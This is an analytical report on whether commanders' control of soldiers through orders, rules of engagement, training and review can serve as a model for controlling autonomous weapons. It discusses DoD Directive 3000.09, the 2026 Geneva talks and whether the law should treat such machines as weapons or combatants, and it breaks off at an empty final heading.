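# Military delegation to soldiers as a model for delegating lethal force to machines

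## How commanders control lethal force without approving each shot

A general with twenty thousand troops approves almost none of the shots they fire, and a captain with a hundred and twenty approves few. Commanders control lethal force mostly in advance, through training, orders and standing limits on when troops may fire, and afterwards, through inquiry and punishment. Some officers, lawyers and officials see this as a model for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Their argument, which this report calls the delegation argument, is that because commanders adequately control soldiers without approving each shot, they can control machines in the same way. The strength of this argument depends first on how commanders control soldiers.

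### The chain of command

Orders travel down a chain of command and reports travel up it. In a modern army the lower part of the chain runs from the battalion (several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel) through the company and the platoon (thirty or forty soldiers under a lieutenant) to the squad and the individual soldier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on military and intelligence uses of artificial intelligence, defines the chain entirely in terms of people, as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective.

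Each commander hands part of his authority to the next one down. Military doctrine attaches a condition to this: a commander can delegate authority but cannot delegate responsibility. A lieutenant who lets a sergeant decide when to open fire still answers to the captain for what the sergeant does with the permission, and the sergeant answers for it too. Delegation adds a responsible person without releasing the one above. (The criminal side of this, superior responsibility, is narrower than the doctrine.)

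### Control before, during and after the shooting

Control begins with training and with doctrine, the standard principles and methods that an army teaches all its members. Months or years before any operation, soldiers learn the basic law of war and how to identify targets, handle prisoners, and start and stop firing on command. A commander can then give a short order and predict roughly what forty people will do, because he knows their habits.

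Commanders issue an operation order days or hours before the operation. Western armies usually write it in five paragraphs: the situation, the mission, the execution, supply, and command and communications. The order gives each unit a task, a time and an area, and often marks lines on the map that nobody may shoot across without asking first. It also includes the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose for units to follow when the plan no longer fits. This statement matters most in the leadership style called mission command.

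Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where, against whom and with what force troops may act. Senior headquarters draft them with legal advice, and governments add political limits, so they are often stricter than the law of war, and they can never be looser. They typically let a soldier fire on a target because of its status (it belongs to a force that higher authority has declared hostile) or its conduct (it attacks, or shows "hostile intent", meaning that an attack is imminent). The rules may also require higher approval for some weapons, such as a colonel's approval before anyone fires artillery into a town. Soldiers usually carry a short version of the rules on a card.

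Within those rules the commander can open or close permission to fire as conditions change, by setting a weapons control status. There are three settings, which The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, sets out as follows:

| Status | What the unit may engage | An unidentified contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a specific order | Do not fire |
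| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | Do not fire |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | May fire |

The change from weapons tight to weapons free matters most because it reverses the burden of proof. A unit on weapons tight may not fire at a radar contact it cannot identify, but on weapons free it may, which moves the risk of a mistake from the unit to the people in the aircraft. This is why the statuses are best suited to air defense, where a commander may know that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be in a given block of sky. Weapons free does not change the law, so a gunner who recognizes an airliner still may not shoot it down.

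The essay proposes putting autonomous weapons under the same three settings and making the commander who sets the status responsible for the result. It would allow tight or free for a machine that hunts warships in a Taiwan Strait nearly empty of civilian shipping, but would require hold in central Tehran. Under hold, the essay says, a human authorizes each engagement. A machine on that setting no longer works as an autonomous weapon, so the proposal does not delegate lethal force to machines in the hardest environment.

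During the operation, leaders supervise by listening to the radio, watching from a vehicle or through a drone's camera, and walking the line. They order a cease-fire when something looks wrong. Nobody can watch forty people at once, so sergeants standing a few meters away do much of the supervising. A soldier who finds that the rules do not fit the situation he faces can also tell the commander, who can change them.

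The last control is review. After an action, units count ammunition, write up shootings and discuss what happened. If someone may have broken the rules, a commander opens an inquiry, which can end in extra training, a reprimand or a court-martial. The findings inform the next unit's training and the next version of the rules. Soldiers know in advance that their actions will be reviewed, which presumably helps restrain their use of force.

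### The legal minimum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, underlies all of these instruments. Three of its rules come up constantly in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and on civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

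Applying the first rule is largely a matter of recognition. The second requires comparing two unlike things, as they looked to the attacker at the time, with no agreed unit of measurement.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, notes that the Pentagon has kept the core definition given above since 2012. The definition depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target, so an old machine with simple code can qualify as an autonomous weapon even though a very advanced drone that waits for a pilot to choose the target does not.

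Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that last rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described one system long in use in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship at close range. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun then finds, tracks and fires at the incoming threats by itself. Horowitz said about forty militaries have used autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s.

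Horowitz's other example is a missile that homes on radar. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is operating somewhere ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance before its seeker switches on, detects a radar and steers into it. Nobody supervises the flight after launch, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar might be on a school or a hospital. He still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, because the pilot had a particular target in mind. The distinction is narrow, because the pilot could instead send the same seeker to circle over a district and strike any radar that came on. The human would then choose an area and a type of target, and the weapon would select the specific target. Some loitering munitions already work that way.

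Newer systems use image recognition instead of a radar seeker. Horowitz described Ukrainian attack drones that can fly the last kilometer on their own after jamming cuts the pilot's link, some by matching camera images against a library of permitted targets.

### Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It replaced a version from November 2012. Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy section sets no scale for "appropriate", which leaves room for the level to vary with the weapon and the mission. Critics and defenders of the directive both rely on this flexibility in their arguments.

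*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version of the US Defense Department's policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a person who approves each engagement. The 2023 version keeps the same approach. An officer can exercise judgment over the use of force hours before an engagement, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

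Several of the directive's more concrete demands resemble the instruments that commanders use on soldiers:

- Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the intentions of commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
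- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
- Whoever authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the relevant treaties, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The last requirement applies only to people. No clause requires the weapon itself to obey the law of war, the way an order would require a soldier to.

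The directive also requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend a base or a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack and engage only materiel targets. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or, as Human Rights Watch observed, the CIA.

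According to Horowitz, Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons. Whether a human takes a substantive part in a given decision to use force depends on separate policy, which government lawyers write with treaty obligations in mind. Public debate tends to miss this distinction.

On June 5, 2026, in NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the defense secretary (now also titled the secretary of war) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called this the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, warned the Pentagon in a letter that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was September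 3, but news coverage into the autumn has not reported a new text. One may exist, but the 2023 version remains the one that outsiders can examine.

The Pentagon sometimes revises such documents without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance holds only if "AI" excludes older automated guns like the Phalanx.

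The department has been slower to put the policy into practice. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, but the Government Accountability Office found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions for the task.

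### A night checkpoint

Suppose a battalion holds a town after heavy fighting, and intelligence officers expect car bombs. One platoon runs a checkpoint on the main road. At two in the morning, a car approaches and does not slow down.

The soldier at the gun has a signal light and a warning line 150 meters out. A car traveling at 60 kilometers an hour reaches him nine seconds after it crosses the line. If his instructions are to let no car that ignores the signals come closer than 50 meters, he has six seconds. A radio call to the platoon leader, who cannot see the car, could take all of that time, so the platoon leader cannot approve each shot. But beforehand, a superior can have concrete blocks placed to slow drivers to 30 kilometers an hour, which doubles the nine seconds to eighteen.

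The table sets out who decides what, and what happens to each decision if an autonomous gun replaces the soldier.

| When | Who decides | The decision | With a machine in the soldier's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days before | Battalion commander | Whether to block this road, at what hours, and how much risk to accept | Stays with the commander, who must also judge whether the machine suits this road |
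| Days before | Battalion commander | Local limits within the rules of engagement; weapons tight as the status | Stays, but someone must turn the words into settings |
| Afternoon before | Platoon leader | Signs, lights, barriers, the warning line, the gun's field of fire | Stays |
| Dusk | Platoon leader | Who mans the gun; briefing and rehearsal | Becomes a decision to activate the gun, for a set time and arc |
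| During the night | Platoon leader | Passing on news (an ambulance is coming), changing the status, ordering a cease-fire | Stays, if the link works and somebody is watching |
| Nine seconds | Soldier | Whether the car is a threat, or the driver is drunk, lost or frightened | Passes to the machine |
| Nine seconds | Soldier | Whether to signal again, fire a warning shot, aim at the engine, aim at the driver or wait | Passes to the machine |
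| Nine seconds | Soldier | When to stop firing | Passes to the machine, unless a supervisor is quick enough |
| Minutes after | Soldier | Helping the wounded; reporting what he saw and why he fired | Falls to other people, who have the machine's log to go on |

In most rows, control stays where it was. This supports the defenders' case, since neither the battalion commander nor the platoon leader would have made the nine-second decisions anyway. But those three rows decide whether somebody lives or dies, and they are where the principle of distinction has to be applied to an actual car.

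"Passes to the machine" is also shorthand, because part of the soldier's decision moves to engineers, testers and officials who will never see this road. The soldier reads "hostile intent" on his card and works out what it means as a car approaches. For the gun, engineers have to translate the phrase months earlier into something a sensor can measure, perhaps a speed, a distance and a number of ignored signals, or else train a classifier on examples of threatening and harmless cars. Testers then check that work. Because a gun that may fire at drivers is not confined to materiel targets, the senior officials designated in Directive 3000.09 also have to approve it twice.

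## The argument from soldiers to machines, premise by premise

When an autonomous gun replaces the soldier at the checkpoint, three decisions pass to the machine, and no commander was making those decisions anyway. Defenders of the delegation argument infer that commanders lose no control in the exchange. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. Commanders adequately control soldiers without approving each shot.
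2. They do so by orders, rules, training and supervision.
3. Each of these means has an equivalent for machines.
4. The success of these means with soldiers does not depend on anything that machines lack.

Therefore commanders can adequately control machines without approving each shot.

People who make the argument tend to leave the fourth premise unstated because the first three can seem sufficient. Whether they are sufficient depends on how strong the conclusion is.

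### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Premise 1 is enough to establish the weak conclusion, that the absence of approval for each shot is not in itself a fault. An opponent of autonomous weapons might hold that lethal force is under control only when a superior approves each use of it, but by that standard every rifle platoon is out of control. The opponent could limit the principle to machines, but would then have to explain why machines need this approval and soldiers do not.

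The strong conclusion is that a machine with equivalents of orders, rules, training and supervision needs no further safeguard, such as a person who verifies its targets or a ban on using it in cities. Premises 1 to 3 cannot establish this because they don't explain why the four means work on soldiers. Rules, for example, may restrain people only because of something in the people who follow them.

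In a hypothetical example, an army's soldiers meet 1,000 harmless cars that look threatening. In 900 cases, the rules tell the soldier to hold fire, and he does. In the other 100, the rules permit him to shoot, but in 90 of these he notices something the rules don't mention, such as a child's face or a driver fumbling with the gears, and waits. The soldiers wrongly shoot at the other ten. The army credits its rules for this record and gives the same rules to machines, which follow them perfectly and shoot at all 100 cars that the rules permit them to shoot at. Premise 3 is true in this example, but premise 4 is false, because the machines shoot at ten times as many harmless cars as the soldiers did.

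Critics name five features of soldiers that would falsify premise 4 in this way. Soldiers have judgment, which lets them handle cases the rules do not cover, and a conscience, which may lead them to refuse a criminal order. They can be punished, which gives them a reason to obey, and they can answer for a wrongful killing. They also differ from one another, so they seldom all make the same mistake at once.

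But a machine that lacks all five can still do as well as a soldier. An unmanned gun can let a car come much closer before it fires, so the army could give it stricter rules. If those rules prevented the wrong shot in 990 cases instead of 900, the machine would fire ten wrong shots, the same number as the soldiers, without noticing any child's face. A critic who refutes premise 4 has therefore shown that the soldiers' record is no evidence for the strong conclusion. The conclusion might still be true of a particular machine, but its defenders would need evidence about that machine.

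The other premises are easier to grant, though each has a weakness. "Adequately" in premise 1 allows for many failures, since soldiers do shoot civilians, prisoners and each other, and armies claim only to keep such cases rare and to punish them. In premise 3, limits on time and area can stand in for orders, coded constraints for rules, testing for training, and a data link with a stop button for supervision. Testing is the least close substitute, because training is supposed to prepare a soldier for situations nobody rehearsed, whereas a test shows how a machine behaved in situations the testers thought of.

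### Soldiers as autonomous weapons

Corn (2016), an American law professor and former Army lawyer, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that soldiers "are, and have always been, 'autonomous' weapons systems", because each soldier must reason for himself in battle. Armies cannot rehearse every situation, so they train soldiers' judgment and hope that it serves the commander's aims, but training cannot guarantee that a soldier will obey the law.

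Yet nobody doubts that a commander may lawfully send soldiers into battle. Corn argues that this is because the law presumes soldiers will use their judgment within the limits set by responsible command, meaning a command that trains and supervises its troops according to the law of war. On this account, a soldier is a lawful "weapon" because other people are confident that he will comply. Corn would apply the same test to machines, so an army should field an autonomous weapon only if it can validate a level of "compliance confidence" analogous to that of a human soldier, or perhaps greater.

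Corn tests the idea on two old weapons, the anti-personnel landmine and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles. The mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the gun has no real capacity to tell an enemy from a civilian. Many states have banned the mine, but the gun has caused no comparable alarm. Corn attributes the difference to where each weapon operates. Anyone may walk across a field, but almost nothing except an attacking missile comes at a warship low and fast over the open sea. So a weapon's surroundings can give people confidence in it even when it discriminates poorly.

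Corn concludes that demands for a blanket ban lack credibility, but he does not conclude that machines are ready, and he warns that development may move faster than legal validation. His version therefore supports the weak conclusion and makes any stronger one conditional on validation. It also avoids relying on premise 4, because an army that has validated the machine itself does not need to know why training works on soldiers.

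The price is that validation has to carry the whole weight, and it is a harder demand than it sounds. An army presumes that a trained recruit will comply because it has long experience of people. It has no such experience of a new targeting program, so it has to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a checkpoint gun would fire on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless cars, testers would need to send about 3,000 harmless cars past it without a single error. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Even then the result would hold only for cars, roads and weather like those in the test. At sea, where the Phalanx meets few kinds of object, such testing is feasible. In a town it may not be, and armies probably have no comparable error rate for soldiers that would tell testers what "analogous" requires. (The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof goes further and holds that no existing analogy fits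 these weapons well.)

### What "control" means

All versions of the argument rely on the word "control", and its meaning can shift between the first premise and the conclusion. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, Smith (2016) distinguishes control as checking, which is the ability to stop or limit an action, from control as commandeering, which implies total authority over it. Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, takes no position on whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

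Commanders control soldiers mostly in the checking sense. A platoon leader can order a cease-fire or take a soldier off the gun, but he does not pull the trigger for him. If premise 1 is about checking, the argument can support only a conclusion about checking machines. An official who assures the public that a weapon is "under human control" may mean that someone can switch it off, while the public thinks that someone chooses the target.

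Smith's example from road traffic shows how loosely "control" can be defined. Two treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, which worried European governments when automated driving arrived. States amended one of the treaties to accept an automated system if it meets international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Smith points out that being able to control something is different from actually controlling it. The same rule for weapons would accept a supervisor with a stop button, even if he had only nine seconds to use it, as he would at the checkpoint.

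The article focuses on machines that restrain people. A smart lock can keep a gun from firing in the wrong hands, and geofencing, which bars a device from certain map areas, might stop a crew from targeting a hospital. A human decision to kill would then be necessary but not sufficient, because either the person or the machine could prevent the attack. Smith worries that slogans about human control could hinder the use of such devices by entrenching what he calls "the myth of individual infallibility". He draws a comparison with cars, which mostly lack speed limiters and alcohol locks although both could save many lives. However, a device that blocks a weapon from firing by mistake could leave a soldier defenseless.

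Smith's point helps defenders of autonomous weapons answer anyone who treats human approval as a guarantee against mistakes, but it doesn't support the strong conclusion. If people and machines both make mistakes, the natural response is to have each check the other, and a machine that fires with no person checking it lacks one of the vetoes in Smith's arrangement.

### The American position and the weapons control statuses

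The United States has framed the question around intention instead of control. In a working paper for UN talks in 2018, its delegation argued that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and of the weapons' operators. The test is then whether a weapon's effects match what those people wanted. Having an operator approve each strike is one way to achieve that, but it can work poorly, for example when the operator has four seconds and a blurred image. Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea in its limits on time and area.

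For many weapons this is persuasive. A missile that steers itself into the radar its pilot meant to hit carries out his intention better than an unguided bomb would. The position also treats the machine as an instrument, and we don't expect instruments to have a conscience. It is less persuasive when the commander has no intention about the particular target. At the checkpoint he wants to stop car bombs and spare families, but he knows nothing about the car now approaching. Something has to classify it as a threat or as a family's car. A gun that does so is doing the soldier's work, so we have to ask again what the soldier brought to that work.

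The essay in The American Mind argues from existing practice. It would put machines under the weapons control statuses on the ground that the "controlling judgment" lies in the status a commander sets and not in each engagement. Some people object that commanders cannot be trusted to set such limits for machines. The essay replies that this objection "proves too much", because the country already trusts the same commanders to set the same limits for soldiers, and a wrong setting also kills civilians when the limits are for soldiers.

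This is a good answer to people who distrust commanders, but many critics distrust the machine. A "weapons tight" order doesn't identify any targets. A commander can rely on it because he believes his gunners can tell an enemy from a bystander, so much of the judgment stays with the gunners after he sets the status.

The author accepts much of this when he allows the tight or free settings in the Taiwan Strait but insists on hold in central Tehran. He considers telling targets apart "nearly trivial" in the strait, where there is little civilian traffic, and notes that incoming missiles may move too fast for any human operator to react. He wants military doctrine to let commanders use the most permissive settings only where telling targets apart is simple.

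Even this confident version of the argument therefore does not support the strong conclusion for cities, where it restores human approval as a further safeguard. The argument is much stronger for the open sea, though it assumes that somebody keeps checking whether the sea is still empty. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, and a war could fill it with refugee boats. A commander who set weapons free on Monday would have to learn of the boats by Wednesday and be able to contact the machines.

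### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have been arguing over the same two conclusions in Geneva. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members generally decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for thirty days to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted a report on September 4, 2026.

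American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text on the contentious last day of drafting, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation. They reportedly removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, language requiring the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision on ethical considerations. The Bulgarian site Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the same investigation but limits the review clause to "certain" military targets, which would make it a much narrower requirement.

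The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had reviewed. Some independent support comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, in which Austria's delegate complains of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch also objected to American and Russian cuts, but the cuts it described, according to IANS, concern other matters, including explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who is responsible for it. The loss of safeguards from the text is therefore well established, but the claim about human review rests on the Post's reporting.

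A good deal of the text survived. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same United Nations meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, despite the cuts, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

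The report also defines the weapons. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to keep the defining paragraph intact (ICRC, 2026). Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch explained on record how he read that paragraph, as another United Nations transcript shows. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets from which the system chooses. Giving a weapon a category of targets does not take it outside the definition. For example, a commander who orders a machine to attack "tanks in this valley" has set its limits but left the selection of targets to the machine.

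Several governments have said what they mean by "control". Turkey's delegate said at the same United Nations session that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This position is close to the weak conclusion. Russia went further at the later meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, and saw no convincing case for any new restriction.

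Someone who accepts only the weak conclusion could welcome the reported deletion of a clause requiring approval of every target, if the clause was that broad. The reported deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to defend from any version of the delegation argument. Commanders can let a trained platoon choose its shots because they know roughly what it will do, and Corn would allow machines only on similar evidence. The Pentagon's directive still requires testing that gives sufficient confidence in how a weapon will perform. The United States may therefore have objected to an international commitment rather than to reliability itself, but the State Department did not answer the Post's questions.

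Reviewing targets also differs from approving shots because staff can often do it hours ahead. According to IANS, an earlier Post report found that American forces had picked out almost 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot within 24 hours of the start of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer could hardly keep up, but twenty people sharing the work around the clock would have almost half an hour for each target. A planned bombing campaign leaves time for this safeguard even if a gun at a checkpoint does not, so the argument against approving each shot does not rule out reviewing planned targets.

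In November the convention's members met to decide what should follow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

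The conference ended early on November 21 with two more years of work planned but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. Beyond that, governments remain largely free to decide what human control of a machine must consist of, as Russia had asked.

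## Whether the law should treat an autonomous weapon as a weapon or as a combatant

International humanitarian law has one set of rules for weapons and another for the people who use them. Crootof (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that a weapon is lawful or unlawful in itself, whereas a combatant may act lawfully or unlawfully. The delegation argument compares a machine to a soldier. If the law cannot treat the machine as a soldier, the argument's proponents have to explain who takes over the soldier's legal duties.

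### The rules for weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the duty is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

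Crootof lists four tests:

- The weapon must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- Soldiers must be able to direct it at a military objective and limit its effects.
- Nobody may intend or expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. (Crootof considers this rule less well established.)
- It must not rely on something that the law specifically bans, such as poison or blinding lasers.

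A rifle passes all four tests, although it can't tell a soldier from a child, because the second requires only that somebody can aim it. Crootof calls this a "low bar" and says the autonomous weapons now in use have cleared it.

States also review new weapons unevenly. Article 36 sets no procedure, and the ICRC's undated overview, *Review of new weapons*, mentions only a few countries with known formal mechanisms. According to Crootof, most states do not publicly acknowledge that they review weapons, and critics complain that a state can avoid a review by presenting a new weapon as a minor modification of an old one.

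### The rules for combatants

A combatant may take part in the fighting, and the enemy cannot prosecute him for killing lawfully. In return, the enemy may kill him at almost any time, unless he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. If the enemy captures him, he becomes a prisoner of war. While he fights, he must himself follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Lawyers cannot inspect and certify a recruit as they would a shell. Crootof writes that states must instead train their forces in the law, so that soldiers come to accept it as their own standard, and must search for and try people accused of grave breaches. The duty to punish assumes that some soldiers will commit crimes, yet the law does not forbid armies for that reason.

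Machines might face stricter rules as weapons than as combatants. The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought so in *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons*, a 2008 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. A weapon is unlawful if by its nature it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, or if nobody can control its effects after release, so designers would have to prove that their machines meet both requirements. A soldier only has to try to make that distinction, and armies may deploy him even though they can't fully control him afterwards. If the law treated machines as soldiers, designers would probably need to show only that the machines perform better than people.

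Crootof reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that autonomous systems are lawful as weapons because people can use them where they will hit only military targets. If the law treated them as combatants, they would have to identify lawful targets by themselves, which she said in 2018 they could not yet do.

Crootof's reading of the weapon test seems better, since it lets a rifle pass. Carpenter is right that the law tolerates a soldier's honest mistakes, but it does so because the soldier was able to judge and tried to judge well. The case for extending that tolerance to a machine without this ability is weak.

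### One drone under both sets of rules

Suppose a battalion commander launches a drone. It circles for up to six hours over a district ten kilometers square, compares the vehicles below with a library of tank images, and dives into the first one that matches.

| Question | If the drone is a weapon | If the drone is a combatant |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it beforehand? | Government lawyers, who review the design and its intended uses | The army, which must teach it the law |
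| Who must tell a tank from a tractor? | The commander, by choosing a place and time in which the drone will rarely err | The drone |
| Who weighs the harm to a bus beside the tank? | The commander, before launch | The drone, as it dives |
| Who holds the legal privilege to kill? | The commander and his crew | The drone |
| May the enemy shoot it down? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it surrender? | No; whoever finds it may keep it or scrap it | It would have to want to stop fighting, and would become a prisoner of war |
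| Can a court try it? | No, only the people who used it | Only if it can act intentionally or recklessly |

The weapon rules fit most rows easily, while the combatant rules lead to absurd results, such as holding a drone in a prison camp. The weapon rules fit less easily in the rows about the tractor and the bus, because the commander has a duty to judge things he will not see.

A hypothetical example shows how much the commander has to know. Suppose the drone's software recognizes 98 of every 100 tanks and mistakes one of every 100 civilian trucks for a tank. On a front line with 50 tanks and 50 trucks, it would match 49 tanks and, on average, half a truck, so about 1 percent of its matches would be wrong. In a district with two tanks and 2,000 trucks, it would match about two tanks and 20 trucks, so ten out of eleven matches would be wrong. Because the same drone's share of wrong matches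 depends on where it is used, a useful Article 36 review would have to say where soldiers may use it, and the commander would have to find out how many trucks are on the road that day.

Surrender raises a similar problem. If a tank crew raises a white flag, nobody may attack them, but the drone recognizes only tanks. An artillery shell can't recognize a white flag either, but it lands within a minute or two of someone's decision to fire, while the drone may strike hours after launch. To meet his duty, the commander needs either a working link to the drone or a much shorter flight. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which Crootof cites, similarly suggests monitoring the weapon or building it to deactivate after a set time.

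### Crootof's objection to every comparison

Crootof argues that each available comparison for these machines is inaccurate in some legally important way. Treating them as weapons understates their independence. A reviewer can test a system for outer space fairly easily because conditions there vary little, but a ground vehicle may encounter conditions in which nobody tested it. A system that keeps learning in the field may become quite different from the one the lawyers approved. Crootof mentions some remedies, including short deployments, regular re-evaluation and a ban on learning how to select targets, but they would probably require new rules.

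The weapon rules are also of little use after an unforeseen disaster. Crootof imagines a system that unexpectedly destroys a hospital. International criminal law generally requires intent or recklessness, so the person who deployed the system would not be guilty, and the deaths would legally be an accident.

Treating autonomous weapons as combatants overstates their independence. An operator can switch one to a mode in which a person approves each attack, programmers can rewrite it, and a hacker might take it over completely. A soldier keeps some power of choice even when coerced or deceived. Soldiers' legal training also relies on the common sense and basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. Punishment would not deter a machine.

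Child soldiers seem a closer match. They act independently, and the youngest arguably cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. But states banned their use mainly to protect children, and a drone needs no protection from the horrors of war. The ban also settles who is guilty, because a commander who uses child soldiers commits a war crime by doing so, and Crootof thinks that he should answer for their unlawful acts too. No such ban covers autonomous weapons. (She finds animals a better comparison still, but there is hardly any law about them.)

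All of these comparisons depend on the weapon having a single body, which malware doesn't have. Crootof also describes a US Navy system that can launch up to thirty small drones that coordinate their flight. Anyone applying the combatant rules to it would have to decide whether it is one combatant or thirty, and whether a distant sensor that guides the drones is part of it.

Crootof observes that both sides in the dispute over a ban switch between the two categories. Supporters of a ban compare the machines to combatants when they object that robots cannot obey the law of targeting, show mercy or answer for crimes, but to weapons when they argue that states can ban them, as they banned blinding lasers. Opponents call the machines weapons that people can use lawfully, but compare them to combatants when they argue that the machines would be more humane than soldiers because they never get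 tired, angry or vengeful. In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of the argument published by Just Security, Crootof admits to having done the same and attributes the switching to poor comparisons, not bad faith.

Switching between the categories of weapon and combatant isn't always a mistake. Crootof notes that a driverless truck may be a vehicle for deciding whether speed limits apply and a driver for deciding who pays for a crash. Someone can also consistently hold that a drone is a weapon and that states should ban it because it cannot do the soldier's work it takes over. Switching becomes a problem when people use it to claim the advantages of both categories. A defender might say that the drone has no duty to tell a tank from a tractor because it is a weapon, and also that we should excuse its errors as we excuse a soldier's, which would leave nobody with that duty.

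Crootof proposes supplementary law that would set standards for training and reviewing these systems and provide a way to assign responsibility for accidents that are bound to happen but can't be foreseen individually. She also calls for a wider discussion of how much human judgment every attack needs. In the shorter article, she proposes that states negotiate a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters" in a new forum, because she thinks discussing these systems alongside traditional weapons is misleading. Governments have so far kept the talks inside the weapons convention.

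### The view that they remain weapons

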